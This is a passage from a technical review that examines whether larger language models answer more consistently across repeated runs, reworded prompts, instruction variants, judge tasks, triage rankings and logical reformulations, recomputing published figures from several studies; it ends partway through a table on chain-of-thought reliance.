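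There is much less evidence on whether models perform consistently across repeated runs, because most of the studies measured accuracy. Yuan and colleagues counted how often a model both succeeded and failed at the same emergency, but their tests included only two pairs of models from the same family, and the study gives sizes for only one pair. The two flight-forecasting studies ran every model at temperature zero and report a single score for each. Chowdhury and colleagues took one answer per question, so their results don't show whether Qwen3.5 27B would get the same 110 questions right if it were tested again.

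## Repeated runs of the same task

Separate groups of researchers at IBM and Princeton gave models the same task several times and concluded that smaller models are often more consistent than larger ones. However, the IBM group checked whether the wording of an answer stayed exactly the same, while the Princeton group mainly checked whether the model succeeded or failed each time.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

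A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature is the setting that determines how strongly those probabilities favour the tokens with high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that a model has only two candidates, "climb" with a score of 2 and "descend" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 it picks "climb" 73% of the time, and at 0.2 it does so 99.3% of the time. The formula has no value at zero, so at that setting the software simply takes the token with the highest score. In theory the model should then produce the same text every time.

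Even when a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, repeated runs of the same task often give different outputs, because computers round the numbers they add up. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each token score comes from many such sums, and language models usually run at lower precision, which rounds more coarsely. If "climb" and "descend" have almost equal scores, a change in the order of addition can reverse their ranking.

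The order of the additions changes mainly because a shared server processes requests from several users together as a batch, and the software divides the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same question can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero. The lab traced the differences to changing batch sizes, then made the output exactly reproducible by writing software that adds the numbers in the same way whatever the batch size.

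Mixture-of-experts models have another weak point. Their router also ranks scores, to decide which experts process each token. When two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, whose different weights can turn a tiny numerical change into a much larger one. Dense models avoid this problem because they have no router.

These differences are more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, for example, an answer of 50 tokens would stay the same in 99.5% of runs, but one of 5,000 tokens would do so in only 61%. Once one token changes, everything after it may change too. Models that reason at length before answering are therefore more exposed than models that answer at once, even when both have the same number of parameters.

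An agent's results also depend on things outside its model. A web search may return different pages from one day to the next. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and it may phrase its replies differently in each run. Setting the agent's temperature to zero doesn't remove either source of variation.

Most of these causes are related to model size. A model with 7 billion parameters can run on a single desktop graphics card with no other users. Operators usually run models with hundreds of billions of parameters on shared servers, and many of the largest open models have a mixture-of-experts design. A large model's outputs could therefore vary more between runs than a small model's because of how its operator runs it.

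*OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents for running buildings, found that very large models can be more fragile when computing resources are short or unstable, because slow responses and timeouts interrupt the work. It recommends switching to a smaller model when the server is overloaded. A hospital or control room that runs a model on its own limited hardware would face the same problem, and a test on a fast commercial service would not reveal it.

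### Identical wording in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco tested whether banks could reproduce a model's answers for an audit. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three large banks from retrieved passages, writing a short client message in a fixed format, and turning a question into a database query. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. Two answers counted as identical only if every character matched.

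The table converts the published percentages into runs.

| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client messages, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 of 16 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite 3 8B | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral Medium | 9 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

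Khatchadourian and Franco concluded from these results that consistency falls as models get larger, and recommended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks. The gap between the two smallest models and GPT-OSS-120B is far too wide to be due to chance, but it is much less clear that size caused it.

GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 117 billion parameters, but only about 5 billion are active for each token. Counting active parameters, it is the smallest of the four models whose size is public. As a reasoning model, it normally writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer, and it has a setting for how much to reason. Khatchadourian and Franco's sample configuration for IBM's service sets the temperature, the random seed and a maximum of 512 tokens, but not the level of reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's poor score could come from its router, its longer output,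 its size or the way the service ran it, and results from one model are not enough to separate these causes.

Without GPT-OSS-120B, the evidence for a size effect is weak. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Granite 3 8B, yet both were perfectly consistent on database queries and client messages. They differed only on the report questions, by 16 identical answers to 12. If the two models were equally consistent, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. At a temperature of 0.2, Llama 70B and Qwen2.5 7B tied at 9 identical answers. Mistral Medium did worse than Llama, but Mistral did not publish its size, so its place in the size order is unknown.

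All five models come from different families, so the study cannot compare models of different sizes within a family. Qwen2.5 7B ran locally through the program Ollama, while the other four ran on watsonx.ai, IBM's cloud service. Where the models ran cannot explain the gap between Granite and GPT-OSS-120B, which used the same service, but a cloud provider may run two models on different hardware and with different amounts of other traffic. Khatchadourian and Franco both work at IBM, which also makes Granite.

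The researchers varied the load on Qwen by sending 1, 4 or 16 requests at once. At temperature zero, all its answers stayed identical. At temperature 0.2, the number of identical answers to the report questions went from 9 to 15 and back to 9, with no clear trend. Swings this large show that 16 runs give only a rough measurement. According to the researchers' confidence interval, even 16 identical answers out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 80%.

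Khatchadourian and Franco go further, attributing inconsistency at this scale to the model's architecture and saying that better settings cannot remove it. The Thinking Machines result they cite suggests otherwise. The lab tested a model about twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B and addressed the inconsistency by changing the software that ran the model.

Identical wording is also a stricter requirement than most operations need. Two database queries can differ by a space and return the same figures, and two clearances can give the same altitude and heading in a different order. A bank that must reproduce a document for an auditor may care about every character, but a grid operator mainly needs to know whether the model would open the same switch. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that identical wording doesn't make an answer right. A small model that gives the same wrong stopping distance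 16 times would get a perfect score for consistency.

### Repeated successes and failures

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues comes closer to what operators need, because its main test of consistency is whether an agent succeeds each time. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations in several steps, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys.

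Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times at temperature zero, except with reasoning models, which kept their providers' default settings because their temperature could not be set. In separate runs, they disturbed the agents' work, for example by introducing faults such as timeouts into a fifth of tool calls. They asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, and used a language model to check for rule violations and judge how serious the violations were.

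Researchers report that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size within model families, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They explain that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more.

The models in the study are poorly suited to testing an effect of size. The figure behind the finding groups them as efficient, frontier or reasoning models. The efficient group consists of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released the two Haiku models in 2024, while the Claude models in the other groups date from 2025 and 2026. The 15 models also don't include a larger version of GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2 appears twice, but as the same model with and without reasoning. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are separate models from the same family and generation,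 and Google does not publish their parameter counts.

Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives separate results for these two models. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Flash, GAIA | Pro, GAIA | Flash, τ-bench | Pro, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Same outcome each time | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
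| Same order of actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Similar time and cost | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Pro and Flash fit the general finding fairly well. Pro is clearly more predictable and more robust than Flash, and slightly safer on τ-bench, but its outcomes are no more consistent on GAIA and less consistent on τ-bench.

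Flash's lead on τ-bench is small, though, and it rests on fewer runs than the paper describes. Five runs of each of the 26 tasks would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives Flash's accuracy of 59.0%. Three runs per task make 78, and 46 successes in 78 rounds to 59.0%. The other τ-bench figures for these models also fit three runs. If each task was run three times, Flash had both successes and failures on 8 of the 26 tasks, and Pro on 10. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take roughly 600 tasks per model, if the two sets of results were treated as independent.

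Older Princeton results on all 50 airline tasks reverse the order, with Pro scoring 0.48 for consistent outcomes and Flash 0.38. These results do fit five runs per task, but some of the tasks had wrong answer keys. Across the three comparisons, Pro and Flash tied once and each scored higher once.

Temperature settings may also have favoured Flash. Rabanser and colleagues class Pro as a reasoning model and Flash as an efficient one. If they followed their own rule for setting temperature, Flash ran at zero while Pro kept a default setting that adds random variation. Pro would then do somewhat better in a fair comparison.

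The two models varied equally in time and cost. The score for this measure is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the tracked resources. Both models scored 0.64 on GAIA, which means that the spread was about 45% of the average, and 0.77 on τ-bench, where it was about 26%. Neither model's timing is nearly as regular as nuclear plants require of their safety systems.

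### Steady failure also scores as consistent

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that does not depend on how capable a model is. Their formula does not quite achieve this, because it gives the same score to a task that always fails as to one that always succeeds. The group acknowledges this on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where it publishes its results. A weak model can look consistent simply because most of its tasks are too hard for it.

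Accuracy also sets a minimum for the score. If a is the average accuracy over all tasks, the average of (2p − 1)² is at least (2a − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists that model's accuracy on τ-bench as 20.5%, so it could not have scored below 0.35, however inconsistent its results were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 59.0%, this minimum is only 0.03. With three runs per task, the lowest score it could have received was 0.11, which would have required mixed results on every task.

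Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76, higher than both Gemini 2.5 models. Haiku succeeded in 16 of 78 runs and GPT-5.5 failed in 16 of 78 (Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page lists its accuracy as 79.5%), so the two have the same minimum score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83, only slightly more than Haiku, although an airline would find GPT-5.5 useful and Haiku nearly useless.

The published scores, based on three runs per task, show how many tasks had mixed results and narrow down how many each model solved or failed every time. The table gives these numbers for seven models on Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page, including GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Some entries are ranges because a mixed task can have one success or two.

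| Model | Successful runs (of 78) | Tasks solved every time (of 26) | Mixed results | Tasks failed every time | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 10 to 12 | 8 | 6 to 8 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 12 to 15 | 10 | 1 to 4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.83 |
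| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 18 or 19 | 6 | 1 or 2 | 0.79 |

Almost all of Haiku's consistency comes from tasks that it failed three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro had at least as many tasks that it solved every time as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fewer that it failed every time. Its consistency score is lower because it sometimes solved tasks that a less capable model would always have failed, which is an improvement for most purposes.

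The group's explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a task. If that were the main cause, larger models should vary more in the actions they take. In the same data, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro varied less than Flash on both sets of tasks, in both the mix and the order of its actions. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.61 for repeating the order of its actions, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.5. Haiku took different routes from run to run but usually ended in the same failure.

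Varied actions do not necessarily produce varied outcomes. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.61 for consistency in the order of their actions, lower than the two Gemini 2.5 models. But they scored 0.83 and 0.84 for consistency of outcomes, well above the 0.73 of the Gemini 2.5 models. The newer models seem to have had several routes to an answer, most of which worked. Having more routes could still make some larger models less consistent, but models failing the same task on every run would explain the published figures better.

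The averages for all 15 agents show a similar pattern. The tracker shows no clear link between size and consistency, but the agents can be grouped by accuracy.

| Accuracy, averaged over both sets of tasks | Number of agents | Average outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3 | 0.73 |
| 44% to 67% | 7 | 0.67 |
| Above 70% | 5 | 0.81 |

The strongest agents were the most consistent, and the weakest were somewhat more consistent than the middling ones. This second difference is small and depends largely on one agent, which had an accuracy of 16.7% and a consistency score of 0.80. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, came from an agent that succeeded in almost exactly half of its runs. The formula allows the most inconsistency at that success rate.

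Results by difficulty support the same conclusion. On GAIA, each agent's consistency typically either rose or fell steadily as the questions became harder. Rabanser and colleagues had thought that agents might be least consistent on the medium questions, after always solving the easy ones and always failing the hard ones. They suggest that some agents were more consistent on hard questions because they failed them so regularly. A strong agent would become less consistent as the questions became harder, since it would always solve the easy ones and only sometimes solve the hard ones.

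Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in programming tasks. The share of successful runs was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of tasks that a system could complete without needing a retry. The gap was largest for systems with moderate performance. Very weak and very strong systems have fewer tasks that they complete on some runs and fail on others.

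A mistake in the Princeton group's first formula had exaggerated such differences. The preprint's formula divided the sample variance, which has K − 1 in its denominator for K runs, by p(1 − p). For any task with mixed results, this gives K/(K − 1), or 1.25 with five runs. Subtracting that from 1 gives a negative number, which the software replaced with zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore got the same score for that task as one that succeeded in two. The corrected formula gives the two agents 0.36 and 0.04. The group reported its finding about size in the preprint, before the correction, and the tracker repeats that finding beside the corrected scores.

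### What a larger model changes for an operator

An operator usually wants to know whether a model that has done a job correctly will do it correctly again. One way to estimate this is to measure the share of successful runs that came from tasks the model solved every time. On τ-bench, this share was between 65% and 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 64% and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro could do more tasks than Flash, and it was about as dependable on the tasks it could do.

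The larger model's advantage is clearer in the simulated cockpit emergencies of *AeroCopilotBench*. Of DeepSeek-V4 Pro's 101 successful runs, 63 (62%) came from emergencies that it handled correctly all three times, compared with 18 of 64 (28%) for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The two Qwen3.5 models were closer, at 29% for the 397B model and 22% for the 122B model. This share tends to rise with accuracy, so it isolates consistency no better than the Princeton formula does. But it excludes consistent failures, which an operator would be unlikely to consider a strength.

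Model generation again made a larger difference than product tier. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lower-tier model from May 2026, solved 19 of the 26 airline tasks every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an upper-tier model from March 2025, solved at most 15 of them every time. However, the Princeton group found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable overall.

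Increasing model size can also make an operator's work harder for a while. Suppose that a small model succeeds at a switching task 10% of the time, a medium one 50% and a large one 90%. Their consistency scores are 0.64, 0 and 0.64. Staff would soon learn not to give the task to the small model. They would be tempted to use the medium model because it often succeeds, even though it fails half the time. They may stop checking the large model's work because it rarely fails.

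Three runs would often miss that last risk. A model with a 90% success rate on a task passes all three runs 73% of the time. Some of the tasks listed in the tables above as solved every time therefore probably have failure rates that no control room would accept. The models may also be less consistent in use than they were in the tests. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may need a temperature above zero to reach its best accuracy, which would make its results vary more than they did in the study.

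## Tests of rewording and logical contradiction

Repeated runs use identical input, but people rarely phrase a request the same way twice, so researchers also test whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question. Other tests check whether its answers to related questions contradict one another and whether its conclusion follows from its written steps.

Rewording a question usually affects larger models less than smaller ones from the same family, at least up to a point. Very few studies of contradictions between answers to related questions have compared several model sizes from one family.

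### The same question in different words

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change of meaning. They ran the models without random sampling, although rounding differences could still have changed a few answers.

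The study includes six sizes of Qwen3. The table shows how often the grade for a model's answer to the original question differed from the model's most common grade across all the wordings.

| Qwen3 model | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
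| 4B | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 8B | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 14B | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

The two smallest models had the study's highest rates, about 23%. Answers to the factual questions could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that consistency rises with size, and the table mostly supports this up to 14 billion parameters. The 32B model did slightly worse than the 14B model on three of the four sets, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On MATH-500, for example, the percentages correspond to 9 changed grades for the 32B model and 8 for the 14B model.

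The 0.6B model's low rate on SimpleQA is another case of steady failure, since it answered none of the original questions correctly. Refusals can also lower the rate. Llama 3 8B had a rate of 15.7% on SimpleQA, while its successor Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, had a rate of 2.6%. On a subset of those questions, Llama 3 8B declined to answer 57% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B declined 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini had a lower rate than GPT-4.1 (6.9% against 13.9%), but it also answered fewer of the original questions correctly (16% against 38%).

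Faghih and colleagues therefore also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording. This share generally rose with ordinary accuracy but always stayed below it. The gap was widest for models of middling accuracy, as in the tests with repeated runs.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason at length improved both accuracy and consistency without any change in size. When models paraphrased the question themselves before answering, six of seven gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, but five of those six also gave many more wrong ones because they declined less often. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%, so an emergency department would be better off using it without the paraphrasing step.

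### Small and large models in three families

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and two paraphrases. Each model was given every wording with the answer options in eight orders, which gives an accuracy for each wording. Choi took the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question and averaged it over all questions. The published score is −log₂ of that average, so a score one point higher means half as much variation. The table converts the scores back into average standard deviations, where lower values mean that accuracy varied less between wordings.

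| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The larger model was steadier in five of the six comparisons between a model under 10 billion parameters and one over 20 billion, with Qwen3 on mathematics the exception. Qwen3 30B has fewer active parameters than the 4B model, so if size is measured by active parameters, the exception is Qwen3 on general knowledge instead. The two Mistral models come from different generations, so newer training may explain some of the difference between them.

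The way Choi chose the questions exaggerates the effect in the Llama family. The benchmark contains only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly under all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, so that model was bound to look unsteady. The comparison between the 70B and 405B models doesn't have this problem, and there the larger model was clearly steadier only on mathematics.

Choi also trained the three smallest models to restate and paraphrase a question before answering. On general knowledge, the variation of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.22 to 0.16, about halfway to the 70B model's level. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B became steadier but its accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B became more accurate on mathematics but slightly less steady, so a buyer could not assume that such training improves both accuracy and steadiness.

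### Ten versions of an instruction

Operators also need a model to follow instructions about the form of its output. Air traffic software, for example, might accept only capital letters or a limited number of words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 541 such instructions, each in ten versions. These were the original, three rewordings, three versions with an extra harmless requirement, and three that changed the task or the requirement slightly, such as "around 450 words" in place of "at least 400". A model passed an instruction only if it followed all ten versions.

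The most striking result was for the instruction to write only in capitals. Qwen3 32B followed it 69.2% of the time but passed only 12.0% of the groups. These percentages are consistent with 25 groups of ten prompts, where the model followed the instruction in 173 of the 250 prompts and in every prompt in 3 of the groups.

Most of that fall comes from requiring ten successes in a row. If each attempt had succeeded independently with a probability of 69.2%, the model would have passed only about 2.5% of the groups (0.692¹⁰). It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. GPT-5 fell from 80.4% to 44.0% on the same instruction. An average of 69% is a poor guide to whether a model will obey every version of an order, but the results do not show that Qwen3 32B is unusually sensitive to wording.

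For four models, Dong and colleagues compared the ten versions with ten runs of the original instruction.

| Model | Original instruction, one attempt | Original instruction, ten successes in ten runs | Ten versions, all successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

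Varying the instruction lowered the score by 12 to 18 points more than repeating it did, even though the repeated runs used random sampling and the varied ones did not. Llama 3.3 70B lost about as many points this way as Qwen3 4B did. A test that only repeated one prompt would have overestimated how dependable all four models were.

Among the Qwen3 models, the share of groups passed in full rose from 22.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58.8% at 8 billion. However, the 14B model passed more groups than the 32B model, even though it was less accurate on the original instructions. Dong and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain size, more parameters are unnecessary for high reliability. Training made a large difference between models of the same size, with Llama 3.1 70B passing 57.1% of the groups and Llama 3.3 70B passing 71.0%.

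A program can check whether a text is in capitals or has the right number of words. When Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B three attempts at each instruction and kept any that passed such a check, it overtook Llama 3.3 70B, which had one attempt. An operator could use the same method to get a command in the right format, but checking whether the command is safe is much harder to automate.

### Rewording the request to a reviewer

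Some organisations use a language model to review another's output or to sort reports into a few categories. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether such a reviewer, or judge, gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded without a change in meaning. The 25 judges decided whether statements were true, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the more relevant of two passages and the better of two replies.

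The researchers sent each set of instructions twice to separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs. Their main measure is the agreement between the two wordings minus the agreement between identical requests. If a judge gives the same verdict 99% of the time on identical requests and 95% of the time after rewording, the rewording has lowered agreement by 4 percentage points.

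The study includes three siblings from the Qwen3 family. The table gives the two kinds of agreement separately.

| Task | Reworded, 8B | Reworded, 14B | Reworded, 32B | Identical, 8B | Identical, 14B | Identical, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 85.2% | 88.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 56.0% | 57.6% | 70.4% | 72.8% | 78.0% | 97.6% |
| More relevant passage | 87.0% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
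| Better reply | 76.9% | 86.9% | 95.4% | 82.7% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Bellibatlu and colleagues found no steady gain on their main measure from a fourfold increase in model size. With rewording, the 8B model lost 3.2 points on relevance, the 14B model 0.4 and the 32B model 3.6. On true-or-false questions, they lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points, respectively.

They caution that the series is incomplete. If a judge's answers to identical requests already vary, rewording has less agreement to reduce, so variation between runs can hide sensitivity to wording. They therefore do not interpret results where agreement on identical requests is below 90%. This rule excludes the 8B model on two tasks and the 14B model on one, leaving only two tasks with results for all three sizes.

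The table also supports a more favourable conclusion about size, because agreement after rewording rose with each increase in model size on all four tasks. A hospital whose staff word their requests differently would get the same verdict more often from the 32B model than from either smaller one, whatever the cause of the remaining disagreements. The Princeton study's robustness scores, which favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro over Flash, are consistent with this. However, differences in how the provider ran the models may also have contributed to the sharp rise in agreement on identical coherence ratings, from 78.0% to 97.6%.

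The software around a model can matter more than its size. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, agreement between its coherence ratings across rewordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. That 23-point drop is larger than the 14 points Qwen3 gained between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The form of the question also mattered, since reducing the five-point scale to "high" and "low" removed nearly three-fifths of the average drop in agreement caused by rewording.

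### Circular preferences in triage

When an emergency department has to rank many patients, it can ask a model to compare them two at a time and build a ranking from the results. This only works well if the comparisons are consistent. If the model puts patient A before B, B before C and C before A, its preferences are circular and no ranking can satisfy all three.

Statisticians have long measured this with Kendall's coefficient of consistency. Suppose that a model compares every pair among n patients, and that patient i comes first in sᵢ comparisons. The number of circular groups of three is

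T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all groups of three, and the second counts the groups that cannot be circular because one patient comes before both of the others. The coefficient is 1 − T/M, where M is the largest possible number of circular groups: n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of patients and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number.

Suppose there are five patients. A, B and C form a circle, all three come before D and E, and D comes before E. A, B and C each win three comparisons, D wins one and E wins none. There are ten groups of three, and the second term is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so T is 10 − 9 = 1. M is 120/24 = 5, and the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

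A score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of consistency with so few patients than it would be with many. Coin flips would make a quarter of the groups of three circular, which gives an average score of 0.5 with five patients but only 0.09 with thirty. Scores for different numbers of patients therefore cannot be compared directly.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient to records of emergency visits and to three sets of records on people who needed housing. For thirty people from each set, the models compared all 435 pairs. For the full housing sets and 500 emergency patients, they compared about 40% of the pairs. The researchers also ranked everyone twice, using separately drawn pairs, and measured how far the two rankings agreed.

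Llama 3 8B had the fewest circular preferences on all four sets of records. Qwen2.5 7B produced the most repeatable rankings on all four, but had the most circular preferences on three of them, including the emergency records. On the emergency records, a department that tested only for circular preferences would have chosen Llama, whose order of patients changed more from run to run than that of either other model.

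All three models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study compares model families and training methods and provides no evidence about size. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, has the same parameter count as Llama 3 8B but usually ranked second on both measures. Pokharel and colleagues listed the two people in each comparison in random order. A bias towards the person listed first would by itself produce circular preferences, and larger models may or may not have this bias.

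### Negation, implication and transitivity

Few studies test other logical relations at several model sizes. The most direct is *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, which tests Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It reports that consistency on transitivity and on some implications often fell as model size increased.

The test uses the probabilities that models assign to possible next words before post-training, rather than their answers to questions. For example, it reads the probability of "airplane" after "A computer is not an". It uses these probabilities to calculate how likely a logical rule is to hold, then rescales the result so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

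This method can give a lower score to a model with more knowledge. The rule "if P, then Q" is broken only when P is true and Q is false, so it holds by chance in three cases out of four. Suppose a small model gives both statements a probability of 0.1. The rule then holds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the rescaled score is (0.91 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.64. A larger model that gives P a probability of 0.9 and Q 0.6 satisfies the rule with a probability of only 0.64, and scores −0.44. The small model scores higher because it gives P a low probability. This effect could explain some of the decline in scores with size, even if larger models do not contradict themselves more often in conversation.

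*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an earlier study that also found no benefit from size alone. Truong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT six tests of negation and found that larger models were no more sensitive to the word "not" than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Only training to follow instructions eased the problem. Those models are several generations old, but a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun, cited in the same paper, found that open models still endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation. An agent that made this mistake with an order not to open a valve would open it.

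*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* provides more recent evidence for product tiers. It contains 350 groups of logically equivalent questions that differ in form. The changes in form include double negation and the contrapositive, which turns "if the breaker is open, the line is dead" into "if the line is not dead, the breaker is not open".

| Model | Groups answered consistently, without reasoning | Groups answered consistently, with reasoning |
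|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed almost all of its contradictions. Contrapositives and double negations caused most of them, while changing active voice to passive caused far fewer. The higher tier was far more consistent when the models ran without reasoning, but the two were almost equally consistent with it. The two tiers may differ in training as well as size.

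A model can also contradict itself when it reviews its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something to a specification, such as an example of a medical concept, and later judge whether it met the specification. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for general test scores.

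The comparison includes no series of models of increasing size, and ten models are too few to establish a general rule. But it does illustrate a practical danger of having a model check its own recommendations. If the model applies the same mistaken idea when it recommends a treatment and when it checks the recommendation, the check will approve the error. Higher self-agreement in a larger model would not by itself make the check safer.

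### Whether answers follow from written steps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Supervisors can use this text to spot a mistake in time, but only if the answer depends on the reasoning. Xin (2026) tested whether it does in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, using a puzzle where every correct step is known. Four letters start in four boxes, and the model must track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one.

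Xin replaced one arrangement in the written solution with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the answer matched what the remaining swaps would produce from the altered arrangement, the model had relied on its written steps. The study covers 25 models and 1,800 puzzles. The table shows the post-trained models from the three families that come in several sizes. Its second column gives the share of unaltered solutions that were correct up to the point of the change.

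| Model | Steps correct before the change | Answer followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.2% | 91.3% |
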